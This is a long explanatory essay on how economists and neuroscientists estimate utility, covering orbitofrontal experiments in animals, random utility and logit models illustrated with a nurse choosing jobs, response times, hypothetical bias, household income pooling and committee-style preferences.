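Recordings can show only that firing correlates with value. To find out whether the firing affects choices, experimenters have to change it. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) describe two such experiments in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*. Monkeys saw two offers one after the other, and an electrode passed a current through the orbitofrontal cortex during either the first offer or the second.

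The earlier experiment, published in 2020, used currents of 25 microamps and above to test whether stimulation shifts choices towards the juice whose offers vary more widely in value. The cells for offered juice adjust their responses to cover the range of values in the session, so a given rise in firing should add more value to a juice with a wider range. For example, if offers of A range in value from 0 to 10 and those of B from 0 to 4, a current that adds a tenth of the range to each raises A by 1 and B by 0.4, so the monkey should shift towards A. Monkeys did shift towards the juice with the wider range, most strongly at 50 microamps. The effect disappeared at 100 microamps or more, where currents disturb cells in more complicated ways. A change in the monkeys' attention would not easily explain the shift, since there is no obvious reason why attention should favour the juice with the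 wider range.

The 2022 experiment used much weaker currents, of 5 to 15 microamps, on two monkeys in 91 sessions of about 400 trials each. The relative value of the juices hardly changed. But when the current came during the second offer, though not the first, the choice curve became flatter, meaning that the monkeys chose less consistently. The monkeys could compare the juices only once they had seen both, so Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison. The monkeys didn't respond more slowly, make more errors or repeat their last choice more often, which counts against the idea that they had lost interest or had trouble moving.

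A random error in the value of each juice would also flatten the curve without moving its midpoint. The argument against this explanation depends on the lack of an effect during the first offer, when the monkey was also working out a value. Oddly, choices became less consistent at 5 to 15 microamps and at 125, but not at 25 or 50. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that weak currents mainly activate inhibitory cells.

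Together, the two experiments are good evidence that this region helps monkeys choose between juices, but they don't show that it compares juice with safety or company on the same scale, or that it works alone.

### Switching the region off in rodents

If the orbitofrontal cortex is where animals compare values, switching it off should impair their choices. Researchers can do this in rodents with optogenetics, in which a virus or genetic modification makes chosen cells sensitive to light, and light from an optical fibre then turns them on or off for a few seconds at a time. Similar experiments have produced opposite results.

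Kuwabara and colleagues let mice choose between water and sugar water. The smell on each side indicated which liquid was available there, and its strength indicated how much. The mice traded quality against quantity much as monkeys do, and on average treated a drop of the better liquid as worth about 2.4 drops of the other. The researchers then used light to switch off the lateral orbital area, which seems to be the rodent counterpart of the region recorded in monkeys, in seven mice. All seven chose less consistently, and their relative values varied erratically from session to session. Most of them also relied more on crude habits, such as favouring one side. The light had no effect on three mice without light-sensitive brain cells.

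The region worked slightly differently in mice than in monkeys. Kuwabara and colleagues recorded 717 cells in eight mice and found some that tracked the value of the offer on one side, whichever liquid it was. The corresponding cells in the monkeys tracked the value of a particular juice, wherever it appeared.

*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) had reported no such disruption in rats. The rats chose between food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate by touching one of two screens. Using light to switch off the medial part of the region in six rats changed neither the exchange rates nor the steepness of the curves. The average exchange rate stayed at about 1.65, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The light was working, because four of the same rats gave up sooner when each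 pellet took more lever presses than the last. The group had already found no effect on choice when they switched off the lateral part in other rats.

Gardner and colleagues also checked whether the rats' exchange rates between three flavours of pellet were consistent. If one banana pellet is worth two bacon pellets, and one bacon pellet is worth one and a half chocolate pellets, then one banana pellet should be worth three chocolate pellets. The rats' choices roughly fitted this rule whether the medial orbitofrontal cortex was on or off. They behaved as if they had a single scale of value, but they didn't need that region to do so.

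*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) then reported the opposite result in rats, which chose between blackcurrant and lemon water. In twelve rats, the researchers switched off the ventrolateral part of the orbitofrontal cortex while the animals looked at the two offers. The rats picked the larger reward less often, and their preferences between the flavours no longer matched their usual ones. But when they saw only one cue and had no choice to make, they still responded faster if it signalled a larger reward. They could apparently still tell how good each offer was, and had trouble only when they had to choose.

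Gore and colleagues suggest that habit might explain the earlier negative results. Their rats had learned about each cue separately and saw pairs only during the test, while Gardner's rats had trained on pairs for weeks and may have learned what to do for each pair. Gardner and colleagues likewise think the region may matter mainly for new or changing choices. This is plausible, but the mice had also practised for weeks, making hundreds of choices a session, and their choices were still disrupted. The studies also targeted different parts of the region, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

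Gore and colleagues also switched off the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper region that receives signals from the orbitofrontal cortex, in six rats. The rats became worse at choosing the larger reward but kept their flavour preferences. If the brain combined flavour and amount into one value and passed on only that value, we would expect switching off a region further along to affect both. Gore and colleagues suggest that a separate pathway might carry the information about flavour.

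### The case against a value signal

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain usually makes choices without computing values. They use "value" to mean a single number for how much an item is worth, on a scale that covers all goods and does more than rank them. They accept that the brain may compute such numbers when it has to.

Their first objection is that nobody can measure value precisely enough to look for it in the brain. Researchers infer value from choices, which also depend on where an animal looks and whether it tends to press the same button twice. Different methods give different values, as preference reversals show. Letting an apple's value depend on whatever the animal has just eaten or seen would only bring back the trivial utility function.

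They also argue that a signal can rise and fall with value without representing it. A more valuable reward attracts more attention, prompts more vigorous movement and is more surprising when it fails to arrive. A cell might also represent only which option is present. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some cells fire more for better options, others fire less, and most show no relationship. If a cell fired at a different rate for each of three options, and those rates were unrelated to value, they would still rise or fall in order of value one time in three by chance. With four options, this would happen one time in twelve. So the objection is serious when an experiment uses only a few pictures, but weaker for the juice experiments, which vary both the type and the amount of juice.

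Hayden and Niv add that many of these signals depend on the alternatives. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found cells that responded weakly to a reward when the other option was better and strongly to the same reward when the other option was worse. Responses in some later recordings were more stable. A signal that changes this way may still help an animal choose between two options, but we can't use it to measure how much either is worth.

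They propose a stricter test. If cells respond to value, two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice together should produce the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 millilitres, even if the animal has never seen the combination before. They knew of no experiment that had tried this. The test would rule out cells that only represent familiar pictures, but not cells that track the volume of juice. Combining two different juices would be a better test, provided the animal doesn't like or dislike the mixture for its own sake.

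Hayden and Niv think researchers cannot separate a signal of value from one of mere preference. To do so, they would need cases where the two differ, but they have no independent measure of value to identify those cases. The makers of early thermometers had no independent measure of temperature either, and they made progress by checking whether instruments agreed. Neuroscientists could similarly test whether a signal recorded in one task predicts choices in quite different tasks. If it did, they would have a reason to trust the signal as a measure of value, though it would not prove that the signal is value.

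The remaining argument is that animals can choose well without computing values. When honeybees need a new home, each scout checks only three or four of the twenty or so features that matter, and judges those badly. Scouts recruit others to the sites they like, and the swarm moves to whichever site attracts enough support first. A researcher who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlated with site quality, although no bee had computed that quality. People also use shortcuts. In the priority heuristic, a person compares gambles on one feature, such as the smallest possible win, and considers another only if the first doesn't decide between them. This rule can produce Allais's pattern of choices without assigning a value to either gamble.

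An animal can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In an actor-critic system, one part, the critic, learns how much reward to expect in a situation. The other part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an action that did better than expected and less likely to repeat one that did worse. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, and always press the third lever. It gets as much juice as possible, but its weights don't show that the fourth lever is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

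People sometimes seem to learn this way. In 2015 Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had participants learn which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When participants then chose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to take the losing one. Hayden and Niv's explanation is that participants had learned to choose that option in its original pair and to avoid the other in its own pair. Participants might instead have learned values relative to each pair. If the winning options earn 0.75 and 0.25 points on average, and the losing ones −0.25 and −0.75, the worse winning option is 0.25 below its pair's average and the better losing option is 0.25 above its pair's average. Under either explanation, participants weren't comparing all four options on one scale.

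### Sripada's defence

Sripada (2026) replies to these criticisms in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. He points to human brain-imaging studies in which activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. This activity also predicts how people trade some of these against others. He also argues that a single scale is efficient. A brain that compared 100 goods in pairs would need 4,950 exchange rates, while one that used a single scale would need only 100 values. This is a reason to expect evolution or learning to favour such a scale, but it doesn't show that brains have one.

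Sripada's reply depends on three distinctions. The first is between using a common currency to decide and using it to learn. A person who learns directly what to do still needs a measure of how well each attempt went. If an action brings both food and danger, something has to combine the two into one number that makes the action more or less likely next time. He argues that this number is a common currency, even if the person never uses it when choosing.

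Hayden and Niv largely accept this point, though they say such rewards needn't be as consistent as economic values. Sripada also claims, less convincingly, that the learned actions themselves carry information about value, because they maximise it. By his own definition, a common currency has to show how much better one option is than another, and the weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 don't.

Sripada's second distinction is between a currency for comparing options and one for comparing the systems that recommend them. Suppose one system in the brain plans ahead and gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while another has simply learned to choose B. The brain can't compare a value of 12 with a habit, but it could choose which system to follow based on how accurate, fast and tiring each one is. Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found that people plan more when the stakes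 are higher, but only if planning makes them more accurate. Sripada thinks people choose heuristics in a similar way, by learning which ones work well for a given kind of problem. He accepts that someone who follows a heuristic isn't choosing between the options directly by value.

Suppose the nurse always picks the job with shorter hours because this rule has served her well and saves her time. The value of the rule might explain why she uses it, but we can't infer from that value how much better the clinic job is for her than the hospital job, or how much pay she would give up for an hour off.

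The third distinction is between a formal currency and a mechanistic one. The utility function of economic theory is formal, because it represents preferences that satisfy certain axioms without describing what goes on in the head. A mechanistic currency is a quantity in the mind or brain that causes people to choose as they do. It can be added up in a way that depends on attention, noise and the other available options, so it can produce context effects. This is Sripada's answer to Walasek and Brown, and it is a good one. His main example is a version of decision field theory, the model that Sotala recommended as an alternative to utility. Sripada counts it as a common-currency model because it adds up advantages on different attributes.

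His reply defends a weaker claim than the one neuroeconomists started with. He says most theorists assumed that the brain uses the common currency at the moment of decision, and he agrees that critics are right to attack the simple model in which it always calculates the value of every option. He still holds that a single scale of value plays an important part in many kinds of decision. He says this view would be wrong in any area where people turned out to choose by fixed rules or by ranks alone.

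The parts of the original claim that Sripada gives up, though, matter most for measuring utility. If the currency works only during learning, a recording made while someone chooses may contain no values to read. If it ranks systems, it doesn't give an exchange rate between goods. If it adds up differently whenever the options change, it won't give each option a fixed number. So far the monkey experiments support the original claim only for juice, but they support it more directly than Sripada's distinctions do, since the electrical current affected values and comparisons while the animals were deciding.

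### What a neural signal would measure

Even a perfect neural signal might not be what economists or philosophers mean by utility. Roberto Fumagalli raised this objection in *The Futile Search for True Utility* (2013) against researchers who hoped to replace the economist's concept with something found in the brain.

An economist's utility function has to fit a person's preferences, however she forms them. Suppose a brain scan shows a stronger signal for tea, but a woman reliably chooses coffee, knows what she is getting and doesn't think she is making a mistake. An economist who wants to predict what she buys should give coffee the higher number. The signal may be one of several influences on her, and it may help to predict what she will do when tired or distracted, but it isn't a reason to rank tea above coffee. If the signal always matched her choices, it would help to explain them, but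 it wouldn't change the ranking.

A matching signal comes in amounts, but those amounts don't by themselves establish more than a ranking. If a neuron fires twice as fast for one juice as for another, the first juice isn't necessarily twice as good, because firing might rise with the logarithm of value, or with its square. To find out which, a researcher would have to connect firing rates to something else, such as the gambles an animal accepts, and would then face the same questions about what gambles measure.

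The gap between a neural signal and what is good for a person is wider. The signals in these experiments relate to what an animal will work for or choose. Neuroscientists call this wanting and distinguish it from liking, the pleasure of having the thing. Someone addicted to a drug may want it intensely while getting little pleasure from it and wishing she could stop. A strong signal for the drug would help explain why she takes it, but would not show that it is good for her. The nurse whose recruiter lied to her might likewise have had a strong signal for the clinic job, though the job was bad for her.

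## Estimating preferences from noisy choices

Most estimates of utility come from choices rather than brain signals, and people's choices are often inconsistent. The pattern of inconsistencies carries information, although revealed preference theory treats each one only as a departure from rational choice. If someone picks tea over coffee nineteen times in twenty, but tea over cocoa only eleven times in twenty, the utility of tea probably exceeds that of coffee by more than it exceeds that of cocoa. Random utility models use this pattern to estimate utilities. In these models, the chance of choosing an option rises with its utility, and the remaining variation in choices is due to noise.

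### From weights to commuters

Thurstone published the first model of this kind in 1927. He supposed that a stimulus produces a slightly different sensation each time, varying around an average. Someone who lifts two weights, A and B, judges A heavier whenever A's sensation is stronger, so she makes more mistakes when the weights are nearly equal. If the variation follows a bell curve, we can calculate from how often she picks A how far apart the two averages are, relative to the size of the variation. Thurstone used the same method to measure opinions, such as how serious people think different crimes are.

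In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a simpler formula. Each option has a positive strength *s*, and A beats B with probability *s*_A/(*s*_A + *s*_B). An option with strength 3 beats an option with strength 1 three times in four. Luce showed in 1959 that the formula follows from the single assumption that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is available. AI developers now use the formula to score chatbot answers from people's comparisons, and some researchers fit random utility models to the choices of AI systems.

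Daniel McFadden brought these ideas into economics. He started from differences in taste. As he recalled in ACCESS Magazine, the costs and other features of the alternatives set a tipping point, and people on either side of it choose differently. In his model, each option has a utility *V* that depends on its measurable features, plus a random error, and people choose the option with the highest total. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the chance of choosing A over B is

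1/(1 + e^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B))).

This is the logit formula, which is the same as Bradley and Terry's with *s* = e^*V*. If the two utilities are equal, people choose each option half the time. They choose the better option 73 per cent of the time when the gap in utility is 1, 88 per cent when it is 2 and 95 per cent when it is 3.

In the early 1970s McFadden's group used models like this to predict what share of commuters around San Francisco would take BART, a rail system that had not yet opened. The official forecast was 15 per cent. McFadden's group predicted 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure was 6.2.

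According to Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer in *Time Will Tell* (working paper 2018, journal article 2021), the error term can stand for mistakes in how someone perceives the options, tastes that fluctuate from day to day, or differences between people that the researcher can't see. The formula is the same in each case, but *V* describes one person's preferences under the first two interpretations and an average across a population under the third.

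### What an hour is worth to the nurse

Suppose a researcher shows the nurse many pairs of jobs. In 100 of the pairs, the hours are equal and one job pays £5,000 a year more. She picks the better-paid job 73 times. In another 100 pairs, the pay is equal and one job requires five fewer hours a week. She picks the job with shorter hours 77 times. The jobs also differ in other ways, such as the ward and the commute, which the researcher treats as noise.

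To get from percentages to utility gaps, we run the logit formula backwards, by taking the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of 73 to 27 give a gap of about 1, so each extra £1,000 is worth 0.2. The odds of 77 to 23 give a gap of about 1.2, so each extra weekly hour costs her 0.24. Her utility for a job is then

*V* = 0.2 × pay in thousands − 0.24 × weekly hours.

The hospital job, at £45,000 for 45 hours, scores 9 − 10.8 = −1.8. The clinic job, at £38,000 for 35 hours, scores 7.6 − 8.4 = −0.8. The clinic job scores 1 higher, so the model predicts that she will choose it 73 per cent of the time, although neither set of pairs involved this trade-off.

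Dividing one weight by the other (0.24/0.2 = 1.2) gives her exchange rate between time and money. She would give up £1,200 a year for each hour off her working week, or about £23 per hour saved. The hospital would have to pay £50,000 for her to choose it half the time. Transport planners put a value on faster journeys in the same way, using fares and travel times. The calculation assumes that each hour off is worth the same as the last, which is doubtful for large changes, but the researcher can test the assumption by including jobs with very short and very long weeks.

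### Utility in units of noise

If we double both of the nurse's weights, the gap between the clinic and the hospital becomes 2. If we also double the size of the random errors, this gap has the same effect as a gap of 1 did before, and she still chooses the clinic 73 per cent of the time. The probabilities for every other pair of jobs are also unchanged, so no number of choices can distinguish the original weights and errors from the doubled ones.

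Researchers deal with this by fixing the size of the noise, usually with a scale parameter set to 1. Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides, warns that a parameter may exist even if researchers can't identify it. The textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* points out that the size of the estimated weights therefore has no meaning of its own. But the exchange rate stays the same, because 0.48/0.4 is also 1.2. The relative value of two juices to a monkey also stays the same when both numbers in its choice curve double.

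The confound matters most when we compare people. Suppose we estimate a colleague's weights as 0.4 and 0.48. She may care twice as much as the nurse about both pay and hours, or she may care exactly as much and choose more consistently. Either way she trades an hour for £1,200, and we can't conclude that a pay rise would benefit her more than the nurse.

Assumptions about noise can also determine which theory of preferences fits people's choices best. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite David Buschena and David Zilberman, who analysed choices between gambles. When Buschena and Zilberman assumed that the noise was equally large for every pair of gambles, other theories fitted the choices better than expected utility, but none did once they let the noise vary from pair to pair.

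Choice frequencies don't reveal even which of two options has the higher utility unless we assume something about the shape of the noise. Suppose the clinic's lead over the hospital is +1 on 70 per cent of days and −4 on the other 30 per cent, perhaps because on some days the nurse badly misses hospital work. She chooses the clinic 70 per cent of the time, but its average lead is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the hospital has the higher average utility for her. The logit formula would put the clinic first because it assumes that the noise is symmetric.

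### How long a choice takes

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that response times can partly replace that assumption. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. According to *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024), there is much laboratory evidence for this, and some from outside the laboratory. Journal editors, for example, take longer to decide on papers of borderline quality. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, found that response times also help predict whether someone will later reverse a choice.

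If the nurse were secretly better off at the hospital, as in the example, her occasional hospital choices would be quick, because the gap on those days is large. Slow hospital choices would count against that story. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a condition. If she chooses the clinic with probability *p*, which is above one half, and *F*_C(*t*) and *F*_H(*t*) are the shares of her clinic and hospital choices that she has made by time *t*, the condition is

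*F*_H(*t*) ≤ [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *F*_C(*t*) for every *t*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* makes this easier to read. Suppose all 100 of her decisions start at once. The condition holds if the running count of hospital choices never exceeds that of clinic choices. If she makes her 30 hospital choices after one second each and her 70 clinic choices after three, the hospital leads 30 to 0 at two seconds, so the data don't settle which job she prefers. But if clinic choices lead 35 to 20 after one second and never fall behind at any time, the clinic's average utility must be at least as high as the hospital's. This is because utility gaps of any given size or larger favour the clinic at least as often as the hospital, so the average can't favour the hospital.

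The argument assumes that larger gaps produce faster choices, by the same rule for both jobs, but it doesn't depend on how much faster. If the noise is symmetric, the data always meet the condition, so a researcher loses nothing by dropping the assumption of symmetry.

If researchers assume that the noise is symmetric, they can also use response times to rank two options that nobody has compared directly. Suppose the nurse usually picks the clinic over both the school and the hospital, but picks it faster over the hospital than over the school. The clinic's lead over the hospital is then larger than its lead over the school, so she should prefer the school to the hospital. The right measure of speed is the time by which half of all her decisions have ended in a choice of the clinic, not her average response time. If she picks the clinic in 80 of 100 trials, the right measure is the time of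 her fiftieth-fastest clinic choice. With symmetric noise, the clinic's lead is above its average in half the trials. Those trials produce her fifty fastest clinic choices, so the fiftieth corresponds to the average lead.

This method correctly predicted 80.7 per cent of the snack choices that researchers had left out when estimating preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, then tried it on two sets of choices between lotteries. In one, 60 people had each made 960 choices, and in the other, 30 people had each made 200. For each person, they ranked the lotteries using only choices that involved a reference lottery, then used the ranking to predict the other choices. They predicted 76 per cent correctly in the first set and 72 per cent in the second. Standard models, which fit a utility function with a fixed shape to the same choices,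 got at most 60 and 59 per cent right.

It isn't clear how much of this gain came from response times. The method also doesn't assume a fixed shape for the utility function, and some of its predictions follow from choices alone. For example, if someone prefers lottery A to the reference and the reference to lottery B, it follows that they prefer A to B. To predict how often people would choose each lottery, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani assumed that noise has the same shape for every pair, and the advantage disappeared. Their predictions were off by an average of 21 percentage points in the first set and 26 in the second, compared with 14 and 19 for the best standard model in each. But no single standard model beat the method in both sets.

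The method is also limited in practice, because people have to make the same choices many times and anything besides strength of preference that affects their speed can mislead the researcher. Someone who has had the same lunch for years may choose it instantly without liking it much. Response times also don't give utility a unit. If every utility gap between options were twice as large, and people took as long over a gap of 2 as they had over a gap of 1, their choices and response times would be the same.

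Response times may help with framing, though. Benkert and colleagues used them to estimate how many people really prefer an option when the wording or the default pushes them towards or away from it. They assumed that the two versions of a question push an indifferent person equally hard in opposite directions. In data that also included a neutral version, their estimate came very close to the choices people made in that version. The same group has also used response times in happiness surveys.

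### When people differ

*Economic Choices* (McFadden, 2000) reports that economists before the 1960s usually explained a market's behaviour as that of one representative person. A logit model with one set of weights for everybody is not much better, because it gets the similarity effect wrong. If people are evenly split between a central flat and a suburban one, and a copy of the central flat is added, Luce's assumption makes all three flats equally likely to be chosen. The model therefore predicts that only a third of people will choose the suburban flat, although half still want it.

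Researchers can avoid this mistake with a mixed logit model, which lets the weights vary from person to person and estimates their distribution. The population's combined choices then no longer follow the logit formula, even though each person's do. If the central flat leads by 4 for half the people and trails by 4 for the other half, the suburban flat keeps 49 per cent of choices after the copy is added.

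Pooling also distorts exchange rates. Suppose two nurses each lose 0.24 units of utility for each extra weekly hour, but an extra £1,000 a year adds 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The first would give up £2,400 a year to work an hour less each week, and the second only £800. The average of their rates is £1,600, while dividing their average weight on hours by their average weight on pay gives £1,200, and neither figure matches either nurse's own rate. An employer who relied on the £1,200 might cut everyone's week by an hour and their pay by £1,000, which would leave the second nurse worse off by her own standards.

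A researcher who sees only one choice from each person can hardly tell differences in preferences from noise. If 73 of 100 nurses choose the clinic, they might all have the same weights and choose erratically, or 73 might firmly prefer the clinic and 27 the hospital. Several choices from each nurse would help separate these cases. Estimates of average willingness to pay also depend on the assumed distribution of weights. If it includes people whose weight on pay is close to zero, the model contains a few people who would pay almost anything for an hour off, and they can dominate the average.

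### Hypothetical and real choices

The nurse in the example was choosing between imaginary jobs. Researchers often have to ask hypothetical questions, because a cleaner river is not for sale and the job they want to study may not exist. People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, which economists call hypothetical bias.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 28 studies that had used the same method to get hypothetical and real values. In the median of their 83 comparisons, the hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one, but some ratios were far higher. The median is a better guide to a typical comparison than the mean, because a few very large ratios can pull a mean up. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, drew on 131 studies. A news release summarized their main result in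 its headline, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018). *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, based on 462 observations from 87 studies, also puts the overstatement at a factor of two.

Some remedies seem to work. In Penn and Hu's data, stressing to participants that honest answers mattered reduced the difference by 95 per cent, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, although earlier studies had cast doubt on such techniques. Even when a remedy corrects the average, some people may still overstate what they would pay while others understate it.

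The harm from this bias depends on its source. If people answer hypothetical questions more carelessly, all the weights shrink in proportion and the exchange rate stays the same. But if people give up imaginary money more readily than real money, the weight on money shrinks by more than the others. If the nurse's real weight on pay were 0.4 rather than 0.2, an hour off would be worth £600 a year to her instead of £1,200. The studies of willingness to pay suggest that the second error is common, so researchers should check a rate from hypothetical questions against some real decisions before relying on it.

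### A range instead of a number

Even if the nurse's answers are sincere and the logit formula is right, 200 choices give only a rough estimate of her exchange rate. With 73 choices out of 100 in one set and 77 in the other, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the value of an hour off her week runs from about £660 to £2,360 a year. If a researcher repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true rate. The interval for the predicted chance that she picks the clinic over the hospital runs from 48 to 89 per cent.

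The researcher can also report this uncertainty as a probability distribution. This method starts with the rates found among nurses in general, then shifts probability towards the rates that make this nurse's own choices more likely. The estimate will still be close to the average nurse's rate after three or four choices, but will depend mostly on her own choices after several hundred. If the researcher starts with no view about the weights, the 200 choices imply a probability of about 96 per cent that the clinic has the higher utility for her. More data could bring this probability close to 100 per cent while the chance that she picks the clinic on a given occasion stays at 73 per cent.

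Intervals like these leave out errors in the method itself. If the nurse overstated the value of an hour by as much as people overstate their willingness to pay, £1,200 would fall to about £890 using Murphy and colleagues' median ratio, or £600 using a factor of two. A researcher can report the results under several such assumptions.

A range can also reflect the nurse's own preferences. If these are incomplete, she may have no exact exchange rate, only a span of rates within which she doesn't rank the jobs. Observing more of her choices would narrow the researcher's statistical interval but not this span. To tell the two apart, the researcher could offer her the "cannot compare" answer that Deparis and colleagues used, and see whether she still gives it after time to think.

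### What would count against the model

Given three options, the logit formula predicts the odds for one pair from the odds for the other two. If the nurse picks the clinic over the school at odds of 2 to 1, and the school over the hospital at odds of 3 to 1, she should pick the clinic over the hospital at odds of 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time. If she does so 78 per cent of the time over many trials, the logit formula is wrong, though noise of another shape might fit. If the figure is 60 per cent, the noise can't be both symmetric and the same shape for every pair, because she would then pick the clinic over the hospital at least as often as she picks the school over it, which is 75 per cent of the time. A figure below 50 per cent rules out symmetric noise of any kind.

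Beyond that point, a researcher can always keep the model consistent with the data by choosing a different skewed noise distribution for each pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that anyone free to make suitable assumptions about noise can "learn" anything about preferences.

Adding an option can test whether the utility and noise of the existing options stay fixed, without assuming a particular distribution for the noise. If people choose one of two flats more often when a third is available, as in the attraction effect, the third flat must be changing the utility or the noise of the original two.

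The most useful test of a model is to predict choices that were not used to fit it and compare the results with those of a simple rule. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani cite a study in which several established ways of measuring attitudes to risk predicted new choices no better than the assumption that everyone picks the gamble with the highest average winnings, which requires no measurement. To find out why a model predicts badly, researchers can give people the same choices again. If a person's second set of choices closely matches the first and the model still predicts them badly, its utility function probably has the wrong form. If the two sets barely match, no fixed utility function could have predicted the individual choices well, and a model can at best predict how often the person picks each option.

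## Households, committees and AI systems

A random utility model can fit any record of repeated choices, including those of a family, a hiring panel or a chatbot. A good fit doesn't mean that the group or system has preferences of its own. Each member of a family has preferences, and whether the family also has a utility function depends on how its members settle their differences.

### The income-pooling test

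Economists traditionally assumed that a family acts as if it were maximising one utility function. Paul Samuelson suggested in 1956 that its members reach a consensus, and Gary Becker suggested in 1981 that one dominant member decides. On either view, what the family buys depends on prices and its total income, not on who receives the money. Economists call this income pooling.

Suppose a couple has £500 a week, of which the wife receives £200, and they spend £100 a month on clothes for themselves. They choose the amounts *w* for her and *m* for him that maximise

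*k* log *w* + (1 − *k*) log *m*,

where *k* is the weight on her preferences. The best they can do is to spend £100 × *k* on her clothes. If *k* is always 0.4, she gets £40 of clothes however they split the income, and the weighted sum is a utility function for the couple. But suppose *k* equals her share of the income. Moving £50 a week from his pay to hers raises *k* to 0.5, and they now spend £50 on her clothes, although prices and their total income are the same as before. So a couple who disagree can still have a joint utility function, as long as the weights on their preferences stay fixed.

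Comparing couples in which the wife earns more with couples in which she earns less can mislead, because a woman who earns more may need more clothes for work. Researchers need a case where money moved between partners for reasons unrelated to how they spend it. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found one in Britain. In the late 1970s the government transferred a substantial child allowance from fathers, many of whom had received it as a tax reduction in their pay, to mothers, who received child benefit in cash. Clothing makes a good test because it is usually obvious who wears it. They found strong evidence that families' spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's when the policy changed.

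Fashions or prices might have changed at the same time, but later work with records of individual households makes that explanation less likely. It found similar shifts among couples with children but not among couples without children, who weren't eligible for the benefit. Other economists studied changes in the level of child benefit after the reform and found that parents spent extra child benefit mostly on goods for adults. This counts against the idea that paying mothers helps children, but it is still evidence against pooling, because parents spent child benefit differently from other income.

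A defender of the single utility function could say that parents think of child benefit as money for the children, whoever receives it. The label would then change how parents see the money, not whose preferences count. The two explanations make different predictions. If only the label matters, paying fathers should have the same effect as paying mothers.

A couple could pass the test without having a joint utility function. *Distributional Effects in Household Models* analyses couples who don't cooperate and shows that they can also appear to pool their income. Suppose each partner decides separately how much to put towards heating, and she pays £20 while he pays £30. If £10 of his income moves to her, she can pay £30 and he can pay £20. The house is as warm as before, each has as much left over, and neither has a reason to change what they pay. This works only while both contribute to the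 same shared good. If she pays for the children's clothes and he pays for the car, a transfer between them changes what the family buys.

### A committee with vetoes

If the couple in the first example bargained afresh every time their incomes changed, an observer might think they were irrational. Decision theorists often argue that an agent without a utility function, like the stamp collector, can be exploited. But in *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argues that a group can avoid exploitation without a utility function.

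His example is someone who likes pepperoni or mushroom pizza better than plain cheese, and likes pizza with both toppings best. She won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. She behaves like a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a trade. Every trade they accept makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off, so no series of trades can leave them with their original pizza and less money.

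With only these four pizzas, a utility function that gives pepperoni and mushroom the same score almost fits. It fails if we add a pizza with extra pepperoni, because the committee prefers extra pepperoni to ordinary pepperoni but won't swap mushroom for either. Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist has the same pattern.

Wentworth adds that any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options match those of some committee whose members all have vetoes. The nurse's two utility functions, one weighted towards time and the other towards pay, could be the members of such a committee, though this doesn't show that there are two agents in her head. A reader of the post pointed out that the result depends mostly on the rule of unanimity. If the mushroom lover could ruin any pizza without mushrooms, the same two members would produce different preferences, which might even form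 a complete ranking. A committee that votes by majority can have circular preferences, like the hiring panel's. Another reader asked which pizza the committee would choose if it had neither. Wentworth answered that its preferences don't settle this and that the choice depends on how the committee works inside.

He was mainly interested in financial markets. Traders accept only the deals that suit them, so they are hard to exploit as a group. But the traders in two markets with the same prices can hold different assets overall if wealth is distributed differently among them. Similarly, the clothes the couple buys depend on which of them has the money.

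Wentworth changed his mind in 2023. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that members of a committee like this can usually do better by giving up some of their vetoes. In their example, the members share a pizza and have these utilities.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If both use their vetoes, they are equally likely to end up with mushroom or anchovy, worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If they agree in advance not to use them, they are equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni, worth an average of 2.5 to David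 and 2 to John. Both gain, and while they keep the agreement they act as if they ranked pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

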